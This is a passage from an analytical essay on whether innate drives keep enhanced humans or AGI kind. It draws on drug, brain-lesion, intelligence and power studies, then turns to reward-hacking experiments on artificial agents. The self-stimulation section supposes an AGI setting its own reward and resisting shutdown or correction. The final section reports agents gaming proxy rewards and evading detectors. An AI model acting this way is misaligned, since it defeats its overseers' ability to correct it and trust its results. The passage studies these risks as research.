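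The salt experiment therefore gives only limited support for anchoring. It shows a drive overriding a learned dislike when the outcome is seconds away and has a taste the brainstem can recognise. An enhanced person or an AGI would do the most good or harm through long plans, where a drive has to act through desires the learner has already acquired. Compassion is also harder to anchor because no innate detector responds to another person's welfare as directly as the tongue responds to salt.

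### Dopamine drugs and compulsive gambling

Parkinson's disease kills cells that make dopamine, a chemical the brain uses both to control movement and to signal reward. Dopamine agonists treat the disease by imitating dopamine. Some patients who take them start gambling, shopping or eating compulsively, or become preoccupied with sex. In 2008 Daniel Weintraub and colleagues presented a survey of 3,090 patients at a conference, and MDedge, a medical news site, reported these rates:

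| Disorder | Taking an agonist | Not taking one |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four below | 17% | 7% |
| Compulsive gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |

The disease itself doesn't seem to be the cause. *Screening for impulse control symptoms in patients with de novo Parkinson disease* (2013) compared 168 newly diagnosed, untreated patients with 143 healthy people. In the patient group, 18.5% had at least one impulse control symptom, compared with 20.3% of the healthy group. Both figures are higher than the 7% in the table because they cover symptoms rather than diagnosed disorders and include behaviour such as spending excessive time on hobbies.

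One-time surveys miss people whose problems come and go. Corvol and colleagues (2018), in *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, followed 411 patients for up to five years. Of those who had no impulse disorder at the start, an estimated 51.5% of dopamine agonist users developed one within five years, compared with 12.4% of patients who never took an agonist. Only 55 patients had never taken one, so the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 30%. Disorders were more common with larger doses and longer use. Levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, was not strongly associated with them.

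Doctors chose who got the drugs, so agonist users may have differed from other patients to begin with. But Corvol and colleagues also found that the disorders gradually went away after patients stopped taking agonists, which such a difference would not easily explain. Personality also matters. *Characteristics of behavioural addiction in Parkinson's disease patients* matched 32 patients who reported compulsive behaviour with 32 who didn't but took equivalent doses of medication. The compulsive patients more often said they had sought novelty before they became ill.

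An agonist changes how the brain handles reward in general rather than adding a new drive to gamble. What a patient starts to want presumably depends on what they had already learned to enjoy. It is also debatable whether the patient's values change. *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson's disease* (2026) defines the problem as a failure to resist an impulse, so a patient may gamble while disapproving of it throughout. The same paper notes that patients tend to under-report such behaviour, which might mean they are ashamed of it or don't see it as a problem.

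The distinction makes little difference to anyone affected by what the patient does. The patients were mostly in their sixties, with decades of settled habits, and a change in reward signalling was enough to disrupt their conduct within a few years. So it would be risky to assume that a well-raised AGI would stay kind if its owners altered its reward function, or that an enhanced adult would stay kind if an implant disturbed their dopamine system.

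### Drugs that reduce appetite and craving

Semaglutide has a much narrower effect. It imitates a gut hormone that reduces hunger, partly by acting on the hypothalamus and brainstem. In 2017 John Blundell and colleagues gave it to 30 adults with obesity for 12 weeks, and gave the same people a placebo for another 12. When the participants could eat as much as they liked, they took in 24% less energy on the drug than on the placebo. They also had fewer cravings and liked fatty foods less.

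The drug may also reduce some cravings unrelated to food. In a nine-week trial that Christian Hendershot and colleagues published in 2025, 48 adults with alcohol use disorder took either low doses of semaglutide or a placebo. Those on semaglutide reported less craving and drank less in a laboratory session where alcohol was freely available, though they didn't drink on fewer days than the placebo group. The trial was small and short, but it was randomised, unlike the Parkinson's studies.

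Stopping semaglutide mostly undoes its effects. In an extension of a large obesity trial, participants regained about two thirds of their lost weight within a year of stopping. They had eaten less for more than a year, but this evidently did not reduce how much food they wanted once the old drive was back at full strength.

Many people who take semaglutide already wanted to eat less, so the drug brings their appetite closer to their existing values. It also suggests that one drive can weaken without obvious damage to the rest of a person's character, which is mildly encouraging for engineers who hope to remove jealousy from a machine. However, jealousy may be harder to isolate than hunger. Hunger has its own hormones and a fairly well-understood circuit, while Byrnes suspects that jealousy and fairness may have the same innate source.

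### A woman without fear

A woman known in the scientific literature as S.M. has a rare disease that destroyed the amygdala on both sides of her brain. Her IQ, memory and language are normal. For *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* (2011), Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues took her to an exotic pet shop when she was 44. She had told the researchers for years that she hated snakes and tried to avoid them. But she held one for over three minutes, rated her fear at no more than 2 out of 10, and asked 15 times whether she could touch one of the larger, more dangerous snakes. In a haunted house, she led the way and startled an actor with a poke to the head. Ten frightening film clips caused her little or no fear, although she laughed at funny clips and was disgusted by disgusting ones.

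She said she disliked snakes, sincerely as far as anyone could tell, but her dislike apparently had almost no influence on what she did when she met one. This is the strongest sign in her case that a value can stop influencing behavior without the drive that normally supports it.

But she hadn't lost the drive itself. According to Feinstein and colleagues, the damage disconnected the circuits in her brainstem and hypothalamus that produce fear from the parts of the cortex that recognise a snake, but left both intact. *Fear and panic in humans with bilateral amygdala damage* (Feinstein et al., 2013) reports a later experiment in which S.M. and two other patients were asked to breathe air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which the body treats as a sign of suffocation. All three had panic attacks. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, they felt more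 fear than nine of the 12 healthy volunteers, but didn't become anxious beforehand when they saw the apparatus being prepared.

This fits Byrnes's model well. He places many of the Thought Assessors in the amygdala, so a patient without an amygdala should still react when a signal reaches the brainstem directly, but not to the thought of what is coming. Similarly, copying a drive accurately into a machine isn't enough if the predictors that connect the drive to the machine's thoughts don't work.

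S.M. also carried a device that prompted her to rate her feelings at random moments, 156 times over three months. She consistently gave the lowest rating to six of the 50 emotion words, including "guilty" and "ashamed". She has been the victim of many crimes but has never been convicted of one. If her ratings are accurate, a person can live within the law while feeling almost no fear, guilt or shame, perhaps because other social drives are enough. One case can't establish this, but it is evidence against treating any single emotion as the foundation of decent behaviour.

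The evidence on generosity is harder to interpret. *Steeper social discounting after human basolateral amygdala damage* (Kalenscher, Lüpken and colleagues, 2025) compares five people in South Africa who have damage to one part of the amygdala with 16 healthy people of similar background. Each participant named eight people, from the person they felt closest to down to a stranger, and decided how much money to share with each. The patients gave less overall, and their giving fell more steeply with social distance. According to Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf, where Kalenscher works, the patients were as generous as anyone else to those closest to them. But in Scientific American's *How a Tiny Brain Region Guides Generosity*, Kalenscher mentions one patient who was ungenerous even to their closest friend.

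An earlier experiment on the same kind of damage, *Generous economic investments after basolateral amygdala damage* (2013), suggests the opposite. Its patients invested unusually generously with another player, although they didn't expect to get more back. Because the two experiments had so few patients and used different games, it isn't clear what this part of the amygdala contributes to kindness. If the 2025 result holds up, the damage mainly reduces kindness toward people outside one's own circle, which for a very powerful mind would be nearly everyone.

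### Psychopathy

Psychopathy combines callousness, shallow emotion and antisocial behaviour, and can occur in people of ordinary intelligence. Byrnes attributes sociopathy, a closely related condition, to low arousal. If he is right, sociopathy shows how a capable learner develops when its social drives are weak from the start. The biological evidence is less clear-cut than this explanation suggests.

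In a 2005 study of more than 3,600 pairs of seven-year-old British twins, Essi Viding and colleagues reported that genetic differences accounted for about two thirds of the gap between extremely callous children and the rest. Bad upbringing alone is therefore unlikely to explain extreme callousness, but the genes involved could act on the cortex as easily as on the hypothalamus.

Many researchers have looked to the amygdala to explain psychopathy. *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* (2013) lists close parallels between people with psychopathy and people with amygdala damage. Both groups startle less when something unpleasant is happening, sweat less before an expected punishment, and have trouble recognising fear in a face. But S.M. is just as fearless and isn't known for cruelty, so psychopathy must involve more than fearlessness. She may also have lost her amygdala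 in late childhood, after several years of learning to care about people.

Brain scans haven't settled the question. The review *The Amygdala and Politics* (2026) notes reports of a smaller amygdala in people with psychopathic traits but calls the relationship complex. Jarkko Jalava and colleagues argued in 2021 that reviews of this research had left out most of the scans that found nothing unusual. Nobody has traced psychopathy to a particular circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem.

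A 2013 experiment by Harma Meffert and colleagues suggests that psychopathic people may have a capacity for sympathy that they seldom use. The researchers showed 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other men videos of hands touching each other lovingly, painfully or in rejection. The brain regions that respond when a person has such experiences were less active in the offenders. When the researchers told everyone to feel what the people in the videos felt, most of the difference disappeared. This is roughly the result to expect if the offenders could simulate another person's feelings but had little innate drive to do so. The result could equally reflect unusual habits of attention.

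Psychopathy is therefore good evidence for Byrnes's view that an otherwise capable mind can lack concern for others, but only suggestive evidence that the missing part is an innate drive in the steering subsystem.

### When the learner is damaged

In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two young adults who had injured the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, before they were 16 months old. A car had run over one, and surgeons had removed a tumour from the other. They grew up in stable homes with educated parents, and their siblings turned out well. Both had normal intelligence but stole, lied, attacked people and neglected their own children, apparently without remorse. They also reasoned poorly about moral questions. People who suffer similar damage as adults often behave badly too, but they usually still know the rules they are breaking.

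Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues found the same contrast in 2014 with a larger group. They asked patients about simple situations in which someone could gain by breaking a rule or hurting another person. Patients with early damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of this region, approved of such acts more often than healthy people did. Patients whose damage occurred in adulthood rejected them as firmly as healthy people did. People with psychopathy answered like the patients with early damage.

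Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex in adulthood still weakens the motive to help. *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation* (2024) tested 25 patients with damage to this region, 15 with damage elsewhere and 40 healthy people. Participants could rest or squeeze a grip to earn money for themselves or somebody else. The researchers estimated how quickly effort reduced the appeal of a reward for each person. When the money went to somebody else, its appeal fell about twice as quickly for patients with ventromedial damage as for those with damage elsewhere. When the money was for themselves, the two groups did not differ.

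As far as anyone knows, the hypothalamus and brainstem were intact in all these patients, so intact drives aren't enough for moral conduct. In Byrnes's model, the cortex has to build the concept of another person's feelings before any circuit beneath it can react to them, and a child with early damage may never learn to build it properly. The cases are also compatible with the explanation that the injury destroyed an evolved module for moral concern.

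Either way, these cases show a risk of cognitive enhancement. Surgeons or gene editors who changed the prefrontal cortex to improve reasoning would be altering tissue that people need in order to care about others. Any harm to a child might not become obvious for years, and an IQ test wouldn't reveal it, since Anderson's two patients scored normally.

Together, the drug studies and clinical cases make it likely that drives are necessary for ordinary human values and continue to influence them in adults. But none of them tests the shared claim, because in every case the drives or their connections changed while ability stayed about the same. For example, a rat that wants salt after an injection shows how strongly a drive can affect a rat, but not whether that drive would still control the behavior of an animal intelligent enough to change its own appetite.

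### Patients who could press the button themselves

In rare cases, people have been able to trigger their own reward circuits. In 1972 the psychiatrist Robert Heath and a colleague described a 24-year-old man with electrodes deep in his brain. They were trying to change his sexual orientation, an aim that no ethics committee would accept today. They gave him a button that delivered a short pulse of current. He pressed it as many as 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when they took it away. Berridge has since pointed out that the published reports describe an intense urge to press more clearly than they describe pleasure.

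Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a more worrying case in 1986. Doctors had implanted an electrode in a woman's thalamus to relieve chronic pain, and she found that stimulation also produced erotic sensations. At her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the stimulator's dial. She tampered with the device to get more current. She sometimes begged her family to limit her access to it, then demanded it back.

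*Aligning Superintelligent Humans* evidently retells the same case, as a warning to people who would enhance themselves through brain–computer interfaces. It argues that the danger to everyone else is limited, because a person who does nothing but press a button isn't much of a threat, and it treats changes that leave ability intact, such as a loss of empathy for outsiders, as more worrying. But the woman stayed active and used her ingenuity to get a stronger signal, and a far more capable person might do the same on a larger scale.

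A machine would have more scope for artificially triggering its own reward, because that reward is a number in a computer and the machine might find a way to set it directly. It would then have a motive to stop people from switching it off or correcting the fault, and it could remain highly competent while doing so. Drives to be kind might not stop this once it had started, because the artificial reward could be larger than the reward those drives give for helping people.

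Neither outcome is inevitable. A learner that has never tried the button has no learned craving for it, and it may refuse to try it for the same reason Byrnes avoids cigarettes. The woman discovered by accident what her electrode could do, and engineers can make such accidents less likely. An implant for improving memory doesn't need a connection to reward circuits, and its user shouldn't set the current. Other people's access also needs limits, because a manufacturer or hacker who could reward a person's brain directly could train that person to want almost anything.

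Two famous patients are also a poor guide to how often this would happen. Well over 100,000 people have received deep brain stimulators, mostly for Parkinson's disease and other movement disorders, and compulsive self-stimulation is very rare among them. However, doctors usually aim these devices at movement circuits and limit how far patients can adjust them. The woman's requests to her family suggest that she still had other values and could sometimes act on them, but she needed relatives who could keep the device from her. It would be much harder to find anyone who could do the same for an AGI far more capable than its keepers.

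## Observations of unusually intelligent and unusually powerful people

Nobody can yet study a greatly enhanced person, but some people are already far more intelligent than average or far more powerful than anyone around them. As far as anyone knows, both groups have ordinary human drives. If intelligence or power regularly made people callous, that would count against the shared claim, because enhancement would give people more of both. Another source of evidence is how populations have responded when technology gave them options that their drives didn't evolve to handle.

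### Intelligence and character

Psychologists have found little evidence that more intelligent people are more malevolent. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) combined 48 samples with 10,313 people. The dark triad consists of psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, which is a cynical readiness to manipulate others. The average correlations of these traits with intelligence ranged from −.05 to .03, where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, a later meta-analysis of 143 studies, found that more intelligent people tended to be slightly less psychopathic. This tendency came from the impulsive, law-breaking side of psychopathy, while superficial charm and manipulation had no relation to intelligence. That suggests more intelligent people have slightly more self-control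 but aren't necessarily kinder.

Studies of kindness itself have also found little relation to intelligence. Anglim, Dunlop and colleagues (2022), in *Personality and Intelligence*, analysed data on 162,636 people and found that the broad traits most closely related to intelligence were openness to new ideas and experiences (a correlation of .20) and neuroticism (−.09). They cite a 2007 meta-analysis that found no relation between intelligence and agreeableness, the trait that includes trust and compassion. Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024) asked 662 people how much they had given to charity and how many hours they had volunteered, and found that both had almost no relation to IQ.

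| Trait or behaviour | Correlation with intelligence | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | −.075 | *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* |
| Machiavellianism | .02 | *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* |
| Narcissism | .02 | *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* |
| Agreeableness | .00 | 2007 meta-analysis cited by Anglim and colleagues |
| Money given to charity | .01 | Erceg and colleagues |
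| Hours volunteered | −.06 | Erceg and colleagues |

Even the largest correlation in the table, for psychopathy, accounts for only about half a per cent of the differences between people (0.075 squared).

An average of zero can hide two opposite trends. In a much larger analysis by Kevin Stanek and Deniz Ones, reported by the online magazine Big Think, compassion correlated with higher general ability, but politeness correlated with lower scores on some tests. This combination would be worrying in Byrnes's model, because a far more intelligent person with more compassion but less respect for norms might somewhat resemble the machine he fears. But the effects are small, and politeness on a questionnaire is a poor measure of scruples, since many rude people keep their promises.

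### Twins, brothers and narrow samples

Swedish government records show larger differences. *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior* (Elinder and Erixson, 2023) linked the military test scores of 1.2 million people, nearly all men, to records of their behavior decades later. People who scored one standard deviation higher (15 IQ points) were 41% more likely to give to charity, 30% more likely to vote in a European election and 14% more likely to own an environmentally friendly car.

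Some of this is confounding, where a third factor affects both things being compared. For example, parents who encourage schoolwork might also encourage giving. When Elinder and Erixson compared twins within 5,890 pairs, the three figures fell to 26%, 11% and 13%. So more than a third of the association with charity, and almost two thirds of the association with voting, came from things that twins share. The rest may be an effect of intelligence, but genes could still explain part of it, because the records don't show which twins were identical, and fraternal twins differ genetically about as much as other siblings. People also counted as givers if they made one gift of 200 kronor (about $20) in four years. The same paper reports that in laboratory experiments where people divide money, more intelligent participants have sometimes given more than others, sometimes less and sometimes the same.

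Research on crime shows a similar pattern. In 2012, Thomas Frisell and colleagues reported that among 700,514 Swedish men, those with lower scores on the same military tests were more likely to have been convicted of a violent crime. The association was about half as strong between full brothers as in the whole population. Convictions also depend on getting caught, which more intelligent offenders may be better at avoiding.

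Restriction of range has the opposite effect, making a real relation look weaker than it is. If everyone in a study is about equally intelligent, small differences in intelligence can't predict much. A standard formula estimates the effect:

correlation in the narrow group = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation in the whole population, and u is the spread of intelligence in the narrow group divided by its spread in the population. Among people with IQs above 130, u is about 0.34, so a correlation of .30 in the population would appear as only .11. A study of geniuses could therefore easily miss a moderate link between intelligence and kindness.

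The later dark-triad meta-analysis may contain an example. It pooled raw data from seven studies, mostly of offenders. The correlation between psychopathy and intelligence was usually about −.1 in the separate studies, but −.32 in the pooled data from 966 people. The separate samples may have been too narrow to show the full relation. But pooling can also create a correlation, for instance if one prison's inmates were both more psychopathic and less educated than those elsewhere. The author gives more weight to the full meta-analysis. If −.32 is right, more intelligent people tend to be less psychopathic, as supporters of enhancement would hope.

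### What intelligent people value

Questionnaires about values give conflicting results. *Higher cognitive ability linked to weaker moral foundations in UK adults* (Zakharin and Bates, 2025) reports two studies with 1,320 people in total. According to GOOD's *smarter people tend to care less about moral values*, people with higher cognitive ability gave less weight to all six values measured, including care and equality as well as loyalty, authority and purity. But PsyPost's *Intelligent individuals tend to value self-directedness and benevolence, study finds* describes research in which more intelligent people gave more weight to benevolence and concern for everyone's welfare, and less to security, tradition and conformity.

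The way people answer questionnaires may explain part of the conflict. People with lower test scores tend to agree more readily with any statement, which could make all their values look stronger. As PsyPost's *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds* points out, Zakharin and Bates relied on self-reports and couldn't tell whether intelligence weakens moral convictions or the reverse. *Intelligence and Moral Development* (2025), a review of research going back to 1941, found recurring problems with how researchers chose participants and measured intelligence.

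Education may matter more than raw ability. In the research on benevolence, the link with intelligence came entirely from acquired knowledge, not from skill at solving unfamiliar problems. *Intelligence predicts progressive views, but only after college* (Petrova, 2026) reports that intelligent children tend to become socially progressive adults, but that this depends heavily on whether they attend college. Enhancement would raise ability directly, so enhanced people's values might still depend on who taught them and what they read.

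One worry is that a kind and very intelligent person might reason their way to a dangerous form of utilitarianism. *Bright mind, moral mind?* (Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues, 2019) reports three studies using dilemmas such as whether to kill one person to save several. More intelligent people were no more likely to choose the sacrifice. This is mildly reassuring, although the dilemmas were imaginary and no participant was intelligent enough to test the worry properly.

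### Cooperation with equals and with others

Experiments with real money show the effects of intelligence more clearly. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, sorted students into higher-IQ and lower-IQ groups without telling them the basis for the sorting. Pairs within each group then played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player earned 48 points in a round if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 50 and the other got 12. After each round, the same pair had a 75% chance of playing another.

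At those odds, a pair plays four rounds on average. Steady cooperation earns each player 4 × 48 = 192 points. A player who always defects earns only 50 + (3 × 25) = 125 if the partner retaliates from the second round on. Cooperation started at about the same rate in the higher-IQ and lower-IQ groups, then rose to between 80% and 90% in the higher-IQ groups and stayed at about 40% in the lower-IQ groups. Players in the lower-IQ groups more often defected after a round in which both players had cooperated, which gained them two points but lost their partner's trust.

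The more intelligent students were apparently no kinder, since they were no more likely than the others to say they cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice. When the researchers lowered the chance of another round to 50%, the benefit of steady cooperation shrank from 67 points to 21, and cooperation was low in both groups in all but one pair of sessions.

In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2023), Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told some players roughly how their intelligence compared with their partner's. More intelligent players cooperated less when they knew about the difference, and their partners more often ended up with the lowest payoff. In another game, both players gained by agreeing on an outcome, but one got 48 points and the other 25. The more intelligent players tried to force the outcome that favoured them. When the smaller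 payoff was only 12, knowing about the difference no longer significantly disrupted agreement. The researchers suspect that less intelligent players were less willing to give in for so little, which discouraged more intelligent players from trying to force the outcome.

These results suggest that enhanced people might cooperate very well with one another and less well with everyone else. The players may have acted from doubt that a weaker partner could keep up a good strategy rather than from malice, but the partner still lost money. In the last version of the game, players also seem to have held back because they expected resistance, and ordinary people might not be able to do much to resist someone far more capable.

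### The most intelligent people on record

Most of this research measures ability only up to a level well below the one that matters for enhancement. The highest category on the Swedish military test includes everyone with an IQ above 126, so a good engineer and John von Neumann could fall into the same category.

The best evidence on people of exceptional intelligence comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began in 1971. It identified children who did exceptionally well on university entrance tests at about 13 and followed them for decades. In 2014 David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and Harrison Kell described 1,650 of them in middle age. Most valued their families highly. Men put more weight than women on careers and income, and less on family and community. These are ordinary priorities, and nothing suggests that exceptional ability had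 given the group unusual values.

An earlier paper from the project compared how much 203 participants cared about things like knowledge, money, beauty, power and helping people at age 13 and again at 33. Their answers were moderately stable, but many had changed their priorities, as people usually do while growing up. The project never tested whether its participants would exploit someone who couldn't resist. Its usual threshold was the top 1%, about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, and its most exclusive group, the top one in 10,000, started at 3.7, while Benson-Tilsen's target for enhancement is seven standard deviations above the mean.

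The criminologist James Oleson's results are less reassuring. He surveyed 465 people with an average IQ of about 149, and they admitted to somewhat more offences than a comparison group. Many belonged to a society for people with very high IQs, and people who join one and volunteer for a survey about crime may be unusual in other ways.

Byrnes sees no obvious relation between intelligence and concern for others, and he gives two examples. Emmy Noether, whose work transformed algebra and theoretical physics, was by his account an all-around good person. William Shockley shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor and later campaigned for racist theories of intelligence. Byrnes thinks there are many confounding factors, and he wouldn't extrapolate far even from a clear pattern.

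If the correlation of −.075 between intelligence and psychopathy could be extrapolated, people seven standard deviations above average in intelligence would average about half a standard deviation below the mean in psychopathy (7 × −.075 = −0.53). But they would still differ from one another in psychopathy almost as much as everyone else does. If intelligence had no effect on psychopathy, and about 1% of people are psychopaths, a thousand enhanced people would include about ten psychopaths. Careful selection could lower that number, though candidates would have a reason to appear kind.

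The extrapolation could also be badly wrong. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen warns that nobody understands the extremes of ability. Someone who is always the cleverest person in the room might stop taking advice, or become overconfident about when it is acceptable to break norms. This might barely show at an IQ of 130, where people still meet others as clever as themselves. Benson-Tilsen compares increasing intelligence without increasing wisdom to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control.

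### Power over others

Powerful people are a closer comparison to AGI, because they can do things that others can't stop. In two experiments published in 2015, Samuel Bendahan and colleagues gave people a little power. Leaders divided money between themselves and their followers, and could take more for themselves, but this reduced the group's total. In the first experiment, with 478 participants, leaders took more when they had more followers and more ways to divide the money. In the second, with 240 participants, people who scored high on a test of honesty behaved better at first, but power still affected them over time. Most participants had said beforehand that a responsible leader wouldn't make such selfish decisions.

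The experiment by Bendahan and colleagues is more convincing than many others on power because its leaders made decisions about real money. Psychologists have often asked people to remember feeling powerful or had them adopt an expansive posture instead. In 2010 Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap reported that such "power poses" changed the hormones and risk-taking of 42 people. Eva Ranehill and colleagues tried it with 200 people in 2015 and found neither effect, though the poses did make people report feeling more powerful. Carney has since said she no longer believes the effect is real. Bendahan and colleagues also reported that leaders with both high power and high testosterone were the most corrupt, but hormone findings like that need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

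Research on wealth has a similar history. A well-known 2012 paper by Paul Piff and colleagues reported that upper-class people behaved less ethically, and that drivers of expensive cars were more likely to cut off pedestrians. But *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial, according to large meta-analysis* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes a much broader review, which found that people of higher social class are slightly more likely to be generous or cooperative. The review shows that a few striking experiments can mislead, but it doesn't refute Bendahan, because wealth isn't the same as power over particular people.

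Power may not affect everyone the same way. In 2012 Katherine DeCelles and colleagues found that feeling powerful made people more selfish if being moral was a minor part of how they saw themselves, and less selfish if it was a major part. This fits Byrnes's account of pride, though it doesn't show how much power someone could have before such pride stopped restraining them.

Some of the best evidence comes from diplomats at the United Nations in New York, who could ignore parking fines until late 2002 because they had legal immunity. Ray Fisman and Edward Miguel counted about 150,000 unpaid tickets over five years. Diplomats from Norway and Sweden had almost none, while Kuwait's had about 250 each. Once the city gained the power to take away diplomatic number plates, violations fell by about 98%. These diplomats presumably had much the same innate drives, yet some obeyed rules that nobody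 could enforce and others didn't. This difference gives some support to the AI researcher Beren Millidge's claim that values are mainly cultural. The fall in violations also shows how much good behaviour can depend on enforcement, which a vastly more capable person or machine might escape.

Stories about rulers are weak evidence about how power affects people. The examples conflict, since George Washington gave up power voluntarily and Robert Mugabe went from liberation hero to dictator. Rulers are also rarely typical people even before they take power, because gaining it often requires ambition and sometimes cruelty. Historians write more about very cruel or very good rulers than about unremarkable ones. And a ruler who turns cruel may have changed, or may have always wanted to be cruel and lacked the opportunity. The biographer Robert Caro leans towards the second view and says that power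 reveals. If he is right, a long record of kindness is limited evidence of how someone will use power, because they built that record while other people could still object. Designers who tested a social-instinct AGI before giving it any power would have the same problem.

### Contraception and engineered food

People who doubt that anyone can align an AGI often cite contraception. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and it did so partly by making sex rewarding. Once people could have sex without having children, many did, and the average number of births per woman worldwide fell from about five in the 1960s to a little over two today.

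The sexual drive has persisted, and so has the drive to care for babies once they are born. Values have been less stable, and people now want smaller families than their great-grandparents did. Contraception isn't the only reason, since French birth rates began to fall in the eighteenth century, long before the pill. Whether this result is acceptable depends on whose standard we use. If evolution were a designer that wanted descendants, it would have failed, but most people who use contraception are glad to have it and don't think their values have gone wrong.

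The example of contraception therefore has different lessons for the two proposals. Designers of a social-instinct AGI would be in evolution's position, because they would install drives to produce a result and the machine might find a way to satisfy the drives without producing it. Supporters of enhancement want people to go on caring about others, and contraception doesn't show people losing a value like that. But the rest of humanity would also be in evolution's position if enhanced people found a way to satisfy their sympathy without benefiting anyone else.

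Engineered food is a clearer failure, because people often regret what they eat. In a 2019 study, Kevin Hall and colleagues kept 20 adults in a research clinic for four weeks. The participants ate mostly ultra-processed food for two weeks and minimally processed food for the other two. Both diets offered the same amounts of calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt, and people could eat as much as they liked. They ate about 500 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet. They gained about 0.9 kilograms on that diet and lost about the same amount on the other.

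Here the drive to eat persisted and people's stated values stayed fairly stable, since most people still want to be healthy. Their behaviour changed because manufacturers found foods that satisfy old appetites unusually well. More than a billion people now live with obesity. Some take drugs such as semaglutide to weaken the drive, which shows that people can use new technology to defend their values as well as to undermine them.

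Sympathy could be vulnerable in the same way. An artificial companion designed to seem delighted by everything its owner did might be more rewarding than a real friend with problems. An enhanced person could build such companions better than anyone now alive, and a machine could build them for itself. People get hungry again after eating and notice when their clothes no longer fit, but someone whose sympathy went to artificial companions might never notice that real people were worse off.

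### Whether moral change is drift or improvement

Moral views have changed even more than diets. Aristotle defended slavery, but Britain abolished it in most of its empire in the 1830s, and Brazil did so in 1888. Moral views can also change within one lifetime. In Gallup polls, American support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to about 70% in the early 2020s. That is far too fast for generational turnover alone to explain, so many people must have changed their minds. In both cases, people's innate drives persisted while their values changed, and whether those values stayed acceptable depends on whether the change was an improvement.

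The philosopher Peter Singer argues in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) that reason leads people to extend moral concern beyond their own group. People who have to justify their conduct to others need reasons that others can accept, and it is hard to find a consistent reason to care only about one's own group. On this view, abolition was more like a discovery than a change of taste. Abolitionists appealed to compassion and to religious principles that many slaveholders also professed. Enslaved people had objected all along, and society needed to listen to these people it had ignored more than it needed a new value.

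The opposing view is that any society will think history has been improving, because it judges the past by its own standards. Suppose a society's view on some question moves one step in a random direction every century. The typical distance between past and present views grows with the square root of the time between them, so the view of nine centuries ago would typically be three steps from today's, the view of four centuries ago two steps, and the view of one century ago one step. History would look like steady progress towards the present even though the changes were random.

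Agreement between societies would be better evidence of improvement if the societies had reached it independently. But modern countries copy one another, and powerful countries have often imposed their views on weaker ones. Societies can also get worse. Germany in the 1930s was one of the most educated countries in the world, and within a few years many of its people came to accept the persecution of their neighbours. Their innate drives didn't prevent this, and resentment and the wish to belong probably contributed to it.

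Some changes might pass a stricter test of whether people in the past would have accepted them after learning the relevant facts and hearing the best arguments. A slaveholder who came to know enslaved people as equals might have accepted abolition, but a devout medieval farmer might have heard every argument for a secular society and still been horrified by it. If so, moral history contains both improvement and drift, which can be hard to tell apart even in hindsight.

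Whether better reasoning improves the values that grow out of human drives matters equally for enhanced people and social-instinct AGI. If it does, more capable minds should end up with better values than ours, so their disagreement with us wouldn't be a failure, and freezing their values in advance would be a mistake. If moral change is mostly drift, minds that think more will drift further, and their drives will rule out only the strangest values. In either case, ordinary people would eventually hear a moral conclusion that seemed wrong to them from someone much better at arguing, and they would have no reliable way to tell whether it was an insight or a mistake.

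## Artificial agents trained with built-in drives or a fixed reward

Programmers can write one reward function, train artificial agents of different sizes on it, and compare how the agents behave. Every agent has the same drives because it runs the same reward code, so a consistent difference in behaviour has to come from the learner. A roughly equivalent experiment in humans would require raising the same child several times, with the same hypothalamus and a larger cortex each time, which is impossible.

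Researchers need a second score, not used in training, to tell whether an agent's behaviour stays acceptable. They call the reward used in training the proxy reward and the second score the true reward. An agent that raises its proxy reward through behaviour that lowers its true reward is reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way its designers didn't intend.

### Larger agents under flawed rewards

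Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran this experiment in four simulated settings: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin treatment for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed rewards, each omitting or misjudging part of the true reward, and trained neural networks of different sizes, the largest between 100 and 10,000 times the size of the smallest. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those it fell abruptly, because the larger networks had switched to a different strategy.

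One of the abrupt changes occurred in a motorway task, where the true reward favoured short journeys but the proxy measured average speed. Smaller networks let a car join from the slip road, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger ones stopped the car before it could merge. Suppose that all 20 cars travel at 20 metres per second if the car merges, and that the other 19 travel at 25 if it stops. Stopping the car raises the average speed from 20 to 23.75 (19 × 25 / 20), but that car never completes its journey.

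The proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in most of the settings, but this didn't prevent hacking. The change was also hard to detect. Pan and colleagues tried several automatic detectors that compared each network's actions with those of a smaller, trusted one. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

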